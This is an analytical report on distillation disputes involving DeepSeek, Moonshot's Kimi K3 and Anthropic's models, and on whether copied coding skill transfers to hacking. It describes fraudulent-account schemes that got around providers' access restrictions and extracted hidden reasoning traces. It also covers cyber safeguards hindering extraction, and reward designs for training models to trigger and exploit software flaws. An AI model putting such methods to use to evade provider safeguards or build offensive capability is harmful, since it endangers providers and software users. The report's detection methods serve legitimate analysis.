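The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. On LiveCodeBench, the first scored 40.2% and the second 57.2%. The second also scored higher in mathematics and science. But R1 itself scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, and its skill came from reinforcement learning on a much larger model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but that surpassing the best existing models takes larger models and more reinforcement learning.

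This result fits the idea that distillation helps a follower catch up with the leader but not pass it. It is weaker evidence about Chinese flagship models, which are large enough to benefit fully from reinforcement learning, so practice would probably compare better with imitation for them than it did in this experiment.

Most recent coding agents use both methods. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that learned from two Chinese open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and then practised with reinforcement learning. It solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. Among the earlier agents it is compared with, one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 39.4%, those trained by fine-tuning alone scored up to 57.6%, and those trained by both scored up to 58.0%. The agents differ in base model and agent program, so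 the effect of reinforcement learning can't be isolated from these scores. The results do show that a developer can build an agent that is strong at software repair without a closed teacher, although the open-weight teachers may themselves have learned from closed ones.

The SWE-smith student, trained on traces alone, fell behind Claude because it often failed to finish tasks. When it finished on its own, its patch was right 60% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude. More than a quarter of its sessions contained a run of ten or more similar actions, usually opening one part of a file after another, compared with under 4% of Claude's. Sessions with such a run failed 89% of the time. In 53% of its failures, the student hit the limit on steps or cost, often before it had changed any code. Simple fixes that interrupted the repetition did not raise its score, so the loops were probably a sign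 that the student could not work out what to do next.

The training method may be part of the reason. The traces came from successful sessions, so they contain few examples of getting badly stuck, and the student model gets little training in what to do when it is lost. Reinforcement learning should help, because it exposes a model to its own mistakes and rewards the attempts that recover from them, but Yang and colleagues did not try it. If this is right, distillation will teach short tasks better than long ones, and developers that lack the chips for long practice sessions will trail furthest on long tasks. That would fit Irregular's explanation of Kimi K3's weakness in multi-stage attacks.

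## What is known about DeepSeek, Moonshot and the models they are accused of copying

The experiments on small models show how much a developer can gain from a teacher, but not whether a particular company used one. The two best-known accusations are that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In both cases the accusers hold most of the evidence and have published little of it. Outsiders can still check some of the claims against release dates and model weights, which are public.

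### OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. The suspicion was natural because R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests only four months after o1 first appeared. But o1 was hard to copy through a customer account. Customers could save its final answers, but OpenAI hid the reasoning traces that led to them, so a customer would have needed another source for those steps.

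During peer review of its R1 paper, which the journal Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has also admitted that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The two statements are compatible, because those answers could have entered the training data without anyone at DeepSeek collecting them on purpose.

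DeepSeek's denial covers only the reasoning examples behind R1. It leaves open whether DeepSeek bought ordinary answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o to fine-tune its chat model, V3. The R1-Zero experiment makes it plausible that DeepSeek didn't need o1's traces, but outsiders can't confirm that it used none, because they can check the training method but not the data.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", in a letter quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

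The word "ongoing" places this activity around the time of the letter, more than a year after R1, so the letter is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1. It is better evidence that DeepSeek still wanted outputs from American models after showing it could train a reasoning model without them. Anthropic says its own logs show that in July 2026 DeepSeek picked out customers who were using certain coding tools, forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus, and extracted reasoning traces that Anthropic would otherwise have shown only in summary. Two American companies therefore say their own records show DeepSeek collecting outputs in 2026, but neither has published records about R1.

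### The dates in the agencies' list

A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 names twelve American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Four of these models look too late for that period. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

DeepSeek kept revising both models after their first release, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. The table compares the release dates.

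| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed US models already available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 2 or 3 of 12 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 2 or 3 |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | 3 or 4 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 8 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 11 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 12 |

The count in the early rows is uncertain because the agencies list a "GPT-4 Mini", a name OpenAI did not use. It could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025.

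Later revisions explain part of the list. If "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, every listed model was available before V3.2 came out, but the agencies' period would then have to run to late 2025 instead of mid-2025. Revisions explain less of the list for R1, which was last revised in May 2025. Four of the twelve models came out too late to have contributed to any version of it, and a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, had been released only six days before the last revision. The simplest explanation is that the agencies grouped about a year of activity under the names V3 and R1.

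Of the twelve models the agencies list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" existed when DeepSeek released R1, the model that started the argument, in January 2025. None of these is a reasoning model, and the list doesn't include o1. The agencies have not said that the company copied o1's reasoning, so they have not contradicted DeepSeek's narrow denial.

Other parts of the advisory are similarly imprecise. The agencies say MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Here too, a later revision (M2.1, in December) would fit. The Moonshot entry lists one Google model under two names, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana". It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use, so Moonshot had no need to access it covertly.

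The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out data acquired by distillation. The figure was always partial, since DeepSeek's own report on V3 says it excludes earlier research and experiments. But the price of the outputs is unlikely to be what makes it misleading. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens in late 2024, so

10 billion tokens × $10 per million = $100,000

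which is under 2% of $5.6 million. The agencies speak of "billions of tokens" for all six companies together. Distilled data could still have saved DeepSeek a great deal of research, but that saving is hard to put a price on, and the agencies don't try.

These errors don't show that the underlying claim is false. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, and someone summarising it could easily have confused model versions. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

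### The claim that Kimi K3 copied Claude Fable 5

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reported that he gave no details of how the government knew. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked him and called such distillation industrial espionage, but she gave no evidence about K3 in the reply quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*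 (2026).

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". Moonshot did not answer reporters who asked about Kratsios's accusation. The general denial by Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin does not settle whether K3's training data included answers from Claude. Moonshot also had money at stake, as Quartz reported that it was about to discuss raising capital at a valuation of up to $50 billion, ahead of a planned listing in Hong Kong.

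Several outside researchers doubted the accusation, some because of the lack of evidence and some because of K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The most specific objection came from Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of Snorkel AI, who said that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

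### What Moonshot could have done in the time

Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, on 9 June. It then suspended the model when US officials raised security concerns, and brought it back on 1 July. K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5 first launched and 15 days after it returned. Moonshot therefore could have used Fable 5 for at most 37 days before K3's launch, minus the length of the suspension.

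Hancock is right about the model as a whole. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes weeks or months, and Moonshot must have finished most or all of it before Fable 5 existed. But distillation usually happens in fine-tuning, which uses far less data.

A rough calculation shows what might fit. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July, about 250,000 a day. Suppose Moonshot had sent requests to Fable 5 at that rate for all 15 days, and each answer was 2,000 tokens long:

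250,000 × 15 × 2,000 = 7.5 billion tokens

The 7.5 billion tokens are nearly twice the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Moonshot trained its earlier model K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in the general stage, about 2,000 times that 7.5 billion. If K3's general stage was of similar size and took 60 days, the same chips could process 7.5 billion tokens in under an hour. Fine-tuning is less efficient, and a developer may go over the examples several times, but it would still take only hours or a few days.

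The main obstacle is the other work a developer does before a launch. Moonshot would have had to collect the answers, throw out bad ones, fine-tune the model, check that the new training had not damaged other skills, run its benchmarks and set up the service for customers. It also had to stop changing the model some days before 16 July. Reinforcement learning normally comes after fine-tuning, and Moonshot could hardly have repeated much of it in the days that remained. Training on Fable 5's answers after reinforcement learning would have been quicker but might have undone some of what the model had learned from it.

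Two weeks is therefore enough for Fable 5 to have influenced K3 somewhat, perhaps on one kind of task or in the style of its answers. Moonshot could also have used Fable 5 to grade some of K3's attempts. Fable 5 is very unlikely to account for most of K3's ability. Kratsios said only that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which would be true even if Moonshot used it only for a small amount of late training. The advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3 is harder to reconcile with the timeline unless Moonshot worked very fast or began in June.

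### Opus is the better-supported teacher

Anthropic's September 2026 report supports the general accusation against Moonshot more than the claim that it copied Fable. Anthropic says that only one distillation case in the report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The only attempt on Fable that the report describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards were spoiling the results. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and that the vast majority went to Opus models.

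This doesn't rule out Moonshot having used Fable as well. Some of the forwarded requests went to other Claude models that Anthropic doesn't name, and Anthropic says Moonshot also had reasoning traces from other sources. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from resellers, or reached Fable through cloud services where Anthropic sees less. But Anthropic has the best records and a strong interest in publishing a case of Fable being copied, and its report doesn't include one for Moonshot.

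The advisory's Moonshot list includes Fable 5 but no Opus model newer than 4.1, which came out in August 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8, and Z.ai and Alibaba were collecting outputs from recent Opus versions. Either Moonshot was using an old Opus model while its competitors used newer ones, or the agencies' list is incomplete.

Kimi K3's benchmarks are ambiguous on this point. Moonshot's own figures, summarised by Willison, mostly put K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5. Student models in published experiments usually end up behind their teachers, so imitating Opus alone probably wouldn't have put K3 ahead of it. Moonshot's reinforcement learning could have, and so could training on Fable's answers. In *On Kimi K3*, a blog post written soon after the launch, thezvi judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was about six months behind the closed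 frontier, with its later training closer to the frontier than its general stage. Later-stage distillation would produce that pattern, but so would good reinforcement learning on a base model trained with less computing power.

The choice of teacher matters less to the cyber lag than the dispute suggests. Fable's safeguards restrict hacking requests, and if they hindered Z.ai, they would probably have hindered Moonshot too. K3 also failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the V8 flaws in the July government tests, so any distillation from Fable did not give it that ability.

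### What account records can prove

A provider's logs are the best evidence of who requested its models' outputs. They contain payment details, network addresses and the requests themselves, which can identify an employer or even a person. Anthropic, for example, traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Logs can also provide exact counts and dates, which could settle whether Moonshot used Fable 5 before K3's launch.

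Attributions of requests to particular companies are weaker when several companies share the same intermediaries. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that assigned the whole pool to one company would overcount that company's requests and miss the other companies'. Transcripts that a developer buys from a reseller appear in the provider's logs under the original user's name or no identifiable name.

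Logs also don't normally show what happened to the answers. A company could collect a million of them to test its own model, to serve its customers or to train on. The requests sometimes reveal the purpose. Anthropic says SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation code and to launch and monitor training runs. It also says Moonshot built a system for extracting reasoning traces from saved exchanges, which is strong evidence of intent to train on them. Anthropic has not shown outsiders the logs, though nothing prevents it from letting a neutral examiner read a sample.

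### Matching text and hidden marks

A finished model can also carry traces of its training data, because it gives a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not. Anyone can compute these probabilities for K3, whose weights are public, but only the provider has the text needed for the test.

Suppose Anthropic picked 1,000 answers that it had sent to accounts it attributes to Moonshot, and 1,000 answers that the same Claude model had written to similar questions but that Anthropic had never sent to anyone. For each answer a, an examiner would compute

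score(a) = log p(a | x) under K3 − log p(a | x) under a comparison model

where x is the question and the comparison model is one that could not have seen either set. If K3 had trained on the delivered answers, their average score should be higher than that of the undelivered ones. The undelivered answers are essential. A model that simply writes like Claude would find both sets fairly probable, and the difference between them would stay near zero.

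A clear positive result would be very hard to explain without distillation, but a negative result would be much weaker evidence against it. A developer may train on each answer only once, mix it with billions of other tokens and then change the model further with reinforcement learning. It may also have rewritten the answers first, as Z.ai did when it had Claude clean up traces before training on them. The forwarded customer requests contain personal information, which Anthropic would have to remove before giving examples to an outside examiner.

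A provider can prepare for such a test by putting a statistical watermark in its answers. A secret key sorts the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the provider makes its model slightly favour one half. The text reads normally, but the favoured half turns up more than 50% of the time. A student that trains on enough of this text may pick up a little of the preference. In 10,000 tokens from an unmarked model, the favoured half should appear about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. If it appeared 5,200 times in a student's text, that would be four standard deviations above the expected count, and an unmarked model would score that high only about once in 30,000 tries.

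Real text is messier than this because words repeat, and a developer can paraphrase the answers to weaken the watermark. Detection also works only if the provider was watermarking its outputs before the student model's developer collected them. The public accusations against R1 and K3 cite neither a watermark nor a matching test.

### A model that gives the wrong name

The evidence that spread fastest was a screenshot of Moonshot's K3 introducing itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how often this happens. On 17 July, with no instructions about its identity, K3 called itself Kimi in six of ten runs and Claude in four. By 20 July, K3 on the same service never called itself Claude in 40 tries, so Moonshot had probably corrected the behavior.

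Ryan Greenblatt's study, from about the same time, was larger and included controls. Neither the Qwen nor the GPT model he used for comparison called itself Claude in 48 tries. K3 called itself Claude mostly in response to one phrasing of the question. When he wrote the beginning of K3's answer, K3 would complete it with dated version names such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude models do not give such names for themselves.

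The version names are more interesting than the name Claude. If Claude never uses them to describe itself, K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's ordinary answers. They appear in a lot of public code and in the records of requests to Anthropic's service, which a developer that saves exchanges would have. The example also points to an Opus model from November 2025, not Fable 5.

A model's claim to be another model is weak evidence of distillation on its own, because models get their names wrong for many reasons. They can learn how an AI assistant introduces itself from the many ChatGPT and Claude conversations on the web. DeepSeek V3 told early users that it was ChatGPT, which could come from deliberate distillation or from the web pages that DeepSeek acknowledges training on. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of current models, found 36 that named themselves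 as a different model on at least one prompt. People had already noticed Claude Sonnet 4.6 claiming to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, which does not prove that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek.

The evidence is also easy to remove. A developer can replace the other model's name throughout its training data, or train its own model to give the right name, as Moonshot may have done within three days. A model that always names itself correctly could therefore have been trained on millions of Claude's answers.

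Moonshot's forwarding of requests complicates the tests further. If a customer's question went to Claude instead of K3, an answer that identified the model as Claude would be accurate. Anthropic doesn't say whether Moonshot still forwarded requests after it launched K3, and Greenblatt's version names suggest that he was talking to another model. But any test through a developer's own service carries this risk. Researchers can avoid it by running the published weights on their own machines, as Irregular did with K3 for its hacking tests. This would also avoid any correction Moonshot made only to its service.

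### Statistical similarity

Researchers can also measure how alike two models are. The LessWrong analysis counted phrases and punctuation in the models' answers to a set of questions that tempted them to lie. Some of the results, with no identity assigned to GLM-5.2 or K3, were:

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
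| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| An em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

K3 uses "genuinely" more often than GPT-5.2 does, but it punctuates like GPT-5.2 and rarely uses Claude's most common opening. Greenblatt similarly found that K3's statements about its values were close to Claude's, while its hidden reasoning was closer to that of OpenAI's models. K3 also behaved as honestly as Claude in these tests, but so did GPT-5.2, so that similarity can't show which model, if any, K3 was distilled from.

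The mixture could mean that Moonshot trained on outputs from both companies, as the agencies allege, or that K3 learned a general assistant style from the web. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and call that part exploratory. They compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, not with Fable 5 or the Opus models that Anthropic names.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than similar style. Two strong models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their agreement is more informative when both are wrong. On a test with four choices, two models that erred independently and at random would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. Real models do so more often, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and because the models were trained on much of the same text. An examiner would need to show that K3 shares more errors with Claude than with other models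 of similar strength, on questions that aren't on the web.

Even shared mistakes would identify a family of models better than a particular model. Anthropic's models resemble each other, so K3 could share Fable 5's mistakes because it had trained on Opus, or it could have picked them up from another open-weight model that had learned from Claude.

An examiner could settle the Fable 5 dispute in a few hours by comparing dates in Moonshot's and Anthropic's records, whereas months of tests on the finished model might not settle it. Moonshot's training records would show when it finalized the data for K3 and when it last changed the weights, and Anthropic's logs would show whether any account linked to Moonshot used Fable 5 before then.

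## Whether better coding brings better hacking skill

Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers concerned programming and agentic work. Training on them shortens the cyber lag only if getting better at programming also makes a model better at hacking. The two skills overlap. To repair a crash, a programmer has to find the code that mishandles an input, work out which inputs reach it and understand what the program does next. An attacker exploiting the same flaw has to do all of that too. But the attacker then has to turn the crash into control of the program, usually against built-in defences, and few programmers ever practise that.

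### Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made the best-known case that coding skill carries over to hacking when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It also said the changes that made the model better at patching flaws had made it better at exploiting them.

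*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own claim is narrower: that it did not train the model explicitly for hacking. A developer can avoid such training and still have security exercises among its coding tasks, or years of public articles about exploits in its general training text. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check either claim. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer its account, because deliberately building a hacking tool would look worse than ending up with one.

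Independent testers have confirmed Mythos Preview's hacking skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which a model has to break a program or system to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It never finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

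The model's hacking skill was still rising late in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested later, finished "The Last Ones" six times in ten and "Cooling Tower" three times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts an early version close to GPT-5.5 and the version Anthropic gave to defenders well ahead. Additional general training or security exercises could explain the rise.

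The jump was larger still on complete exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. With two hours per flaw and the targets' main defences switched off, Opus 4.6 built 15 working exploits that used the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview built 157. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card also describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many general benchmarks, so general ability and hacking skill rose together, as the account implies.

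Ten times as many exploits need not mean ten times the ability. An exploit is a chain of steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes a chain of n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

If an exploit takes 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 90% raises the chance of completing all of them from about 1% to about 12%. This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and a model can retry one that fails. Still, a modest gain in reliability, of the kind coding practice might bring, could cause a sudden jump in successful exploits.

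The same arithmetic puts a student model further behind its teacher on longer tasks. Suppose the teacher's p is 0.9 and the student's is 0.8. On two-step tasks the student comes fairly close, succeeding 64% of the time against the teacher's 81%. On 20-step tasks it succeeds about a tenth as often as the teacher. A student could therefore be good at programming and poor at the hardest exploits, as Kimi K3 was, even if no provider had blocked any outputs.

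Longer-term trends are also consistent with coding skill carrying over to hacking. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. However, the two trends would also rise together if developers had trained models on both kinds of task at once.

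Even if Anthropic is right, its account is about a model that learned to code through Anthropic's own training. A student model that copies coding answers may not get the same side benefit in hacking.

### How a coding student did on hacking tests

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the SWE-smith student, which learned software repair from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sessions, on 323 CTF challenges from three public sets, written for school students, university students and professionals. It solved 41 (12.7%). A comparison model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which had not trained on Claude's sessions, solved 75 (23.2%).

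On these figures, copying Claude's coding made the model worse at hacking. But nearly all of the loss was on the school-level set, where the student solved 31 of 91 challenges and the comparison model solved 62. Both did badly on the two harder sets, where the student solved 10 of 232 and the comparison model 13. The student can repair real software but solved only half as many school-level challenges as the comparison model, so it has probably lost something other than security knowledge. A smaller version of the student solved nothing. Zhuo and colleagues read its sessions, found that it failed to follow basic instructions, and blamed overfitting to software engineering. The larger version could still follow instructions, and they concluded that debugging skills do not transfer to security.

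It is unclear which model was used for comparison. The Cyber-Zero paper calls it Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the same team's next paper lists identical scores under Qwen2.5-Coder, the coding version that the student started from. If the first label is right, the two models differed in more than training on Claude's sessions.

A second result avoids the problem of lost instructions. Zhuo and colleagues then trained both models on the same security data, which raised the SWE-smith student to 26.3% and the comparison model to 27.9%. Once both had been trained on how to behave in a hacking exercise, the one that had learned from Claude's coding had no advantage.

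That is good evidence that training on a few thousand Python repairs doesn't make a small model a better hacker. It is weaker evidence about companies that distil at scale, because they collect many kinds of coding and agentic work and train much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, became much better at exploits even though the company's engineers had filtered out the security data they could identify. K3.1 Pro is larger than the SWE-smith student, trained on a broader range of tasks, and learned by practice as well as copying. No published experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

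### Training small models on hacking competitions

Security data raised the scores of small models much more reliably. In each of two experiments, Zhuo's team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and other models on records of CTF sessions.

Cyber-Zero built its training data from 6,188 public write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved a challenge. Many of the original challenges no longer run, so the researchers simulated them with two copies of DeepSeek-V3. One copy played the competitor. The other played the computer, so no command ran on a real machine. It used the write-up to invent plausible output for each command and sometimes gave the competitor a hint. The researchers kept the 9,464 sessions that ended with the right flag, excluding competitions that appeared in the tests.

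The second experiment used challenges that do run. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 challenges from an archive kept by Arizona State University and put each in its own isolated environment. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder attempted them, with write-ups as hints where the researchers could find any, and solved 274. The researchers kept at most two successful sessions per challenge, which left 486.

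The table gives the percentage of challenges solved, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison:

| Test | Qwen3-32B before training | After Cyber-Zero data | After CTF-Dojo data | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 school-level challenges) | 65.9 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 university-level) | 4.7 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Cybench (40 professional-level) | 5.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
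| All 323 | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 39.0 |

Both students outscored DeepSeek-V3, which scored 30.3% and had produced much of their training data. This is probably because the write-ups gave DeepSeek-V3 solutions it could not have found alone, and the researchers then kept only its successful attempts. No closed American model supplied any of the data. The CTF-Dojo researchers left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because of restrictions on distilling them. At this level of difficulty, human-written write-ups can partly replace a frontier teacher.

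The gains shrink as the challenges get harder. The students nearly matched Claude on the school-level set but still failed more than four-fifths of the university and professional challenges. The professional score's rise from 5.0% to 17.5% is only five more challenges out of 40. All three sets are easy by 2026 standards, and Epoch AI considers Cybench essentially saturated by Mythos Preview.

### What a running target adds

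The argument against coding skill carrying over to hacking is that exploit work depends on feedback. Someone writing an exploit tries something, sees how the program responds and adjusts. A small error can crash the program instead of giving the attacker control, and reading the source code often won't reveal why. Records of a teacher model's sessions show how the target responded to the teacher's attempts, but not how it would have responded to the student's own mistakes.

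The two experiments give this some support. Qwen3-32B solved 32 more challenges after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 real sessions, and 37 more after training on Cyber-Zero's 9,464 simulated ones. Part of the difference could be diminishing returns, since the first few hundred examples usually help most. But results for the smaller 14-billion-parameter model suggest this isn't the full explanation. Its score on the school-level set fell from 60.4% to 58.2% after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which would be roughly 950 sessions, but reached 71.4% after training on 486 real sessions. The two data sets also used different challenges and partly different teacher models, so feedback from a real machine may not account for the whole gap.

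Simulated sessions did work in the end, so competition exercises don't require a running target. But neither experiment tested long attacks, because the researchers limited sessions to 40 turns and dropped any longer than 32,768 tokens. Mythos Preview usually needed well over 100 turns for a complete exploit against V8, and AISI found that it was still making progress on the simulated networks when it reached the token limit. A developer that wants its model to learn from attacks this long must find a teacher that will carry them out, or let the model practise.

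### Why a crash makes a good reward

Practice requires an automatic check, and many security tasks come with a cheap one. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, gives a model the description of a flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. A computer then runs the input on two versions of the program:

reward = 1 if the flawed version crashes and the repaired version does not, otherwise 0

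The second condition stops a model from earning the reward by crashing the program in some unrelated way. The check doesn't require a person to read the answer or a stronger model to supply one. It is close to the reverse of the check for software repair, because it rewards a trigger that makes a working program fail rather than a patch that makes a failing test pass.

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs and records the crashes, has built up a large public stock of tasks of this kind. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of OSS-Fuzz cases, in which the model can interact with the running program. Each training step covered 1,568 tasks, a mix of coding, general, visual and security work, with 16 attempts at each. Xiaomi reports that scores on its own cyber test rose along with the coding scores. It also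 reports that reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million.

Xiaomi's training included security tasks, so its result can't show whether coding practice alone would have raised the cyber scores. Xiaomi may also have distilled Claude, as Anthropic accuses it and other developers of doing. But the result shows that an open-weight developer can train a model on coding and hacking in the same run for a sum that many companies could afford.

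Other security tasks also have automatic checks. A CTF challenge ends with a flag that is either right or wrong. The CTF-Dojo software builds a working challenge in about half a second, while an expert can need an hour, and 650 of the 658 environments passed every test. ExploitBench checks even V8 exploits in stages. It reruns an exploit with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so a copied memory address won't pass, as Cheng and colleagues note.

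Checking in stages also helps a weaker model start learning. If only full exploits were rewarded, the model would fail nearly every attempt and learn little. With credit for each stage, an attempt that reaches stage 5 earns more than one that stops at stage 3, so training can favour it even though neither takes control of the program. *Mastermind* (2026) describes a method like this that rewards intermediate milestones on CyberGym tasks.

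All-or-nothing rewards may be enough for simpler tasks. *Antares* (2026) describes using them to train small models to locate flaws in large code projects, but only after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. A developer with graded tasks has less need for that initial round, which is where a teacher model helps most.

Automatic checks have gaps. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases. This makes it harder to measure a particular skill, but it matters little to a developer training a model to attack, since an unintended exploit is still an exploit. Flaws that cause no crash are harder to practise on. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, the program is still running normally, so someone has to write a special check to detect the flaw. Stealth is harder still to practise. Training only on networks like AISI's,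 where setting off alarms carries no penalty, would not reward a model for avoiding them.

### Which security skills copied coding would bring

Coding skill copied through distillation would probably help most with finding flaws, which depends largely on reading code. Epoch AI treats discovery and exploitation as separate skills. On its combined index of mostly exploit-focused tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not establish a comparable jump in discovery. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's project had also paid for far more searching.

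Earlier models already seem to have been good at finding security flaws. AISLE, a security startup cited by Epoch AI, claims that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, after other AI tools had already searched the code. If earlier models were already this good at finding flaws, an open-weight developer that copies a frontier model's coding probably also gets much of this skill.

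Triggering a known flaw should come next, because it is the part of an attack closest to debugging. On ExploitBench, the Chinese models came much closer to the public American ones at triggering flaws than at gaining control of memory. The remaining gap in triggering is also the kind that reinforcement learning on crashes can close without a teacher model.

Copying ordinary coding answers probably gives a model very little of the skill needed to build complete exploits against hardened software, which the models on public sale in May could barely do. Distillation could still help indirectly, by giving the student enough early successes to make its own practice efficient. After that, its progress depends mainly on how much practice its developer can run. If this is right, cutting off teacher models would delay the hardest hacking skills by making practice less efficient, but limits on chips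 would delay them more.

Carrying out long network attacks is the hacking skill a model is least likely to gain from distilled coding ability. The SWE-smith student model already got lost in long code-repair sessions, and a network attack takes many more steps. GLM-5.2 likewise lagged further behind frontier models on AISI's simulated network than on AISI's narrow tasks.

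## Whether a student model inherits its teacher's refusals

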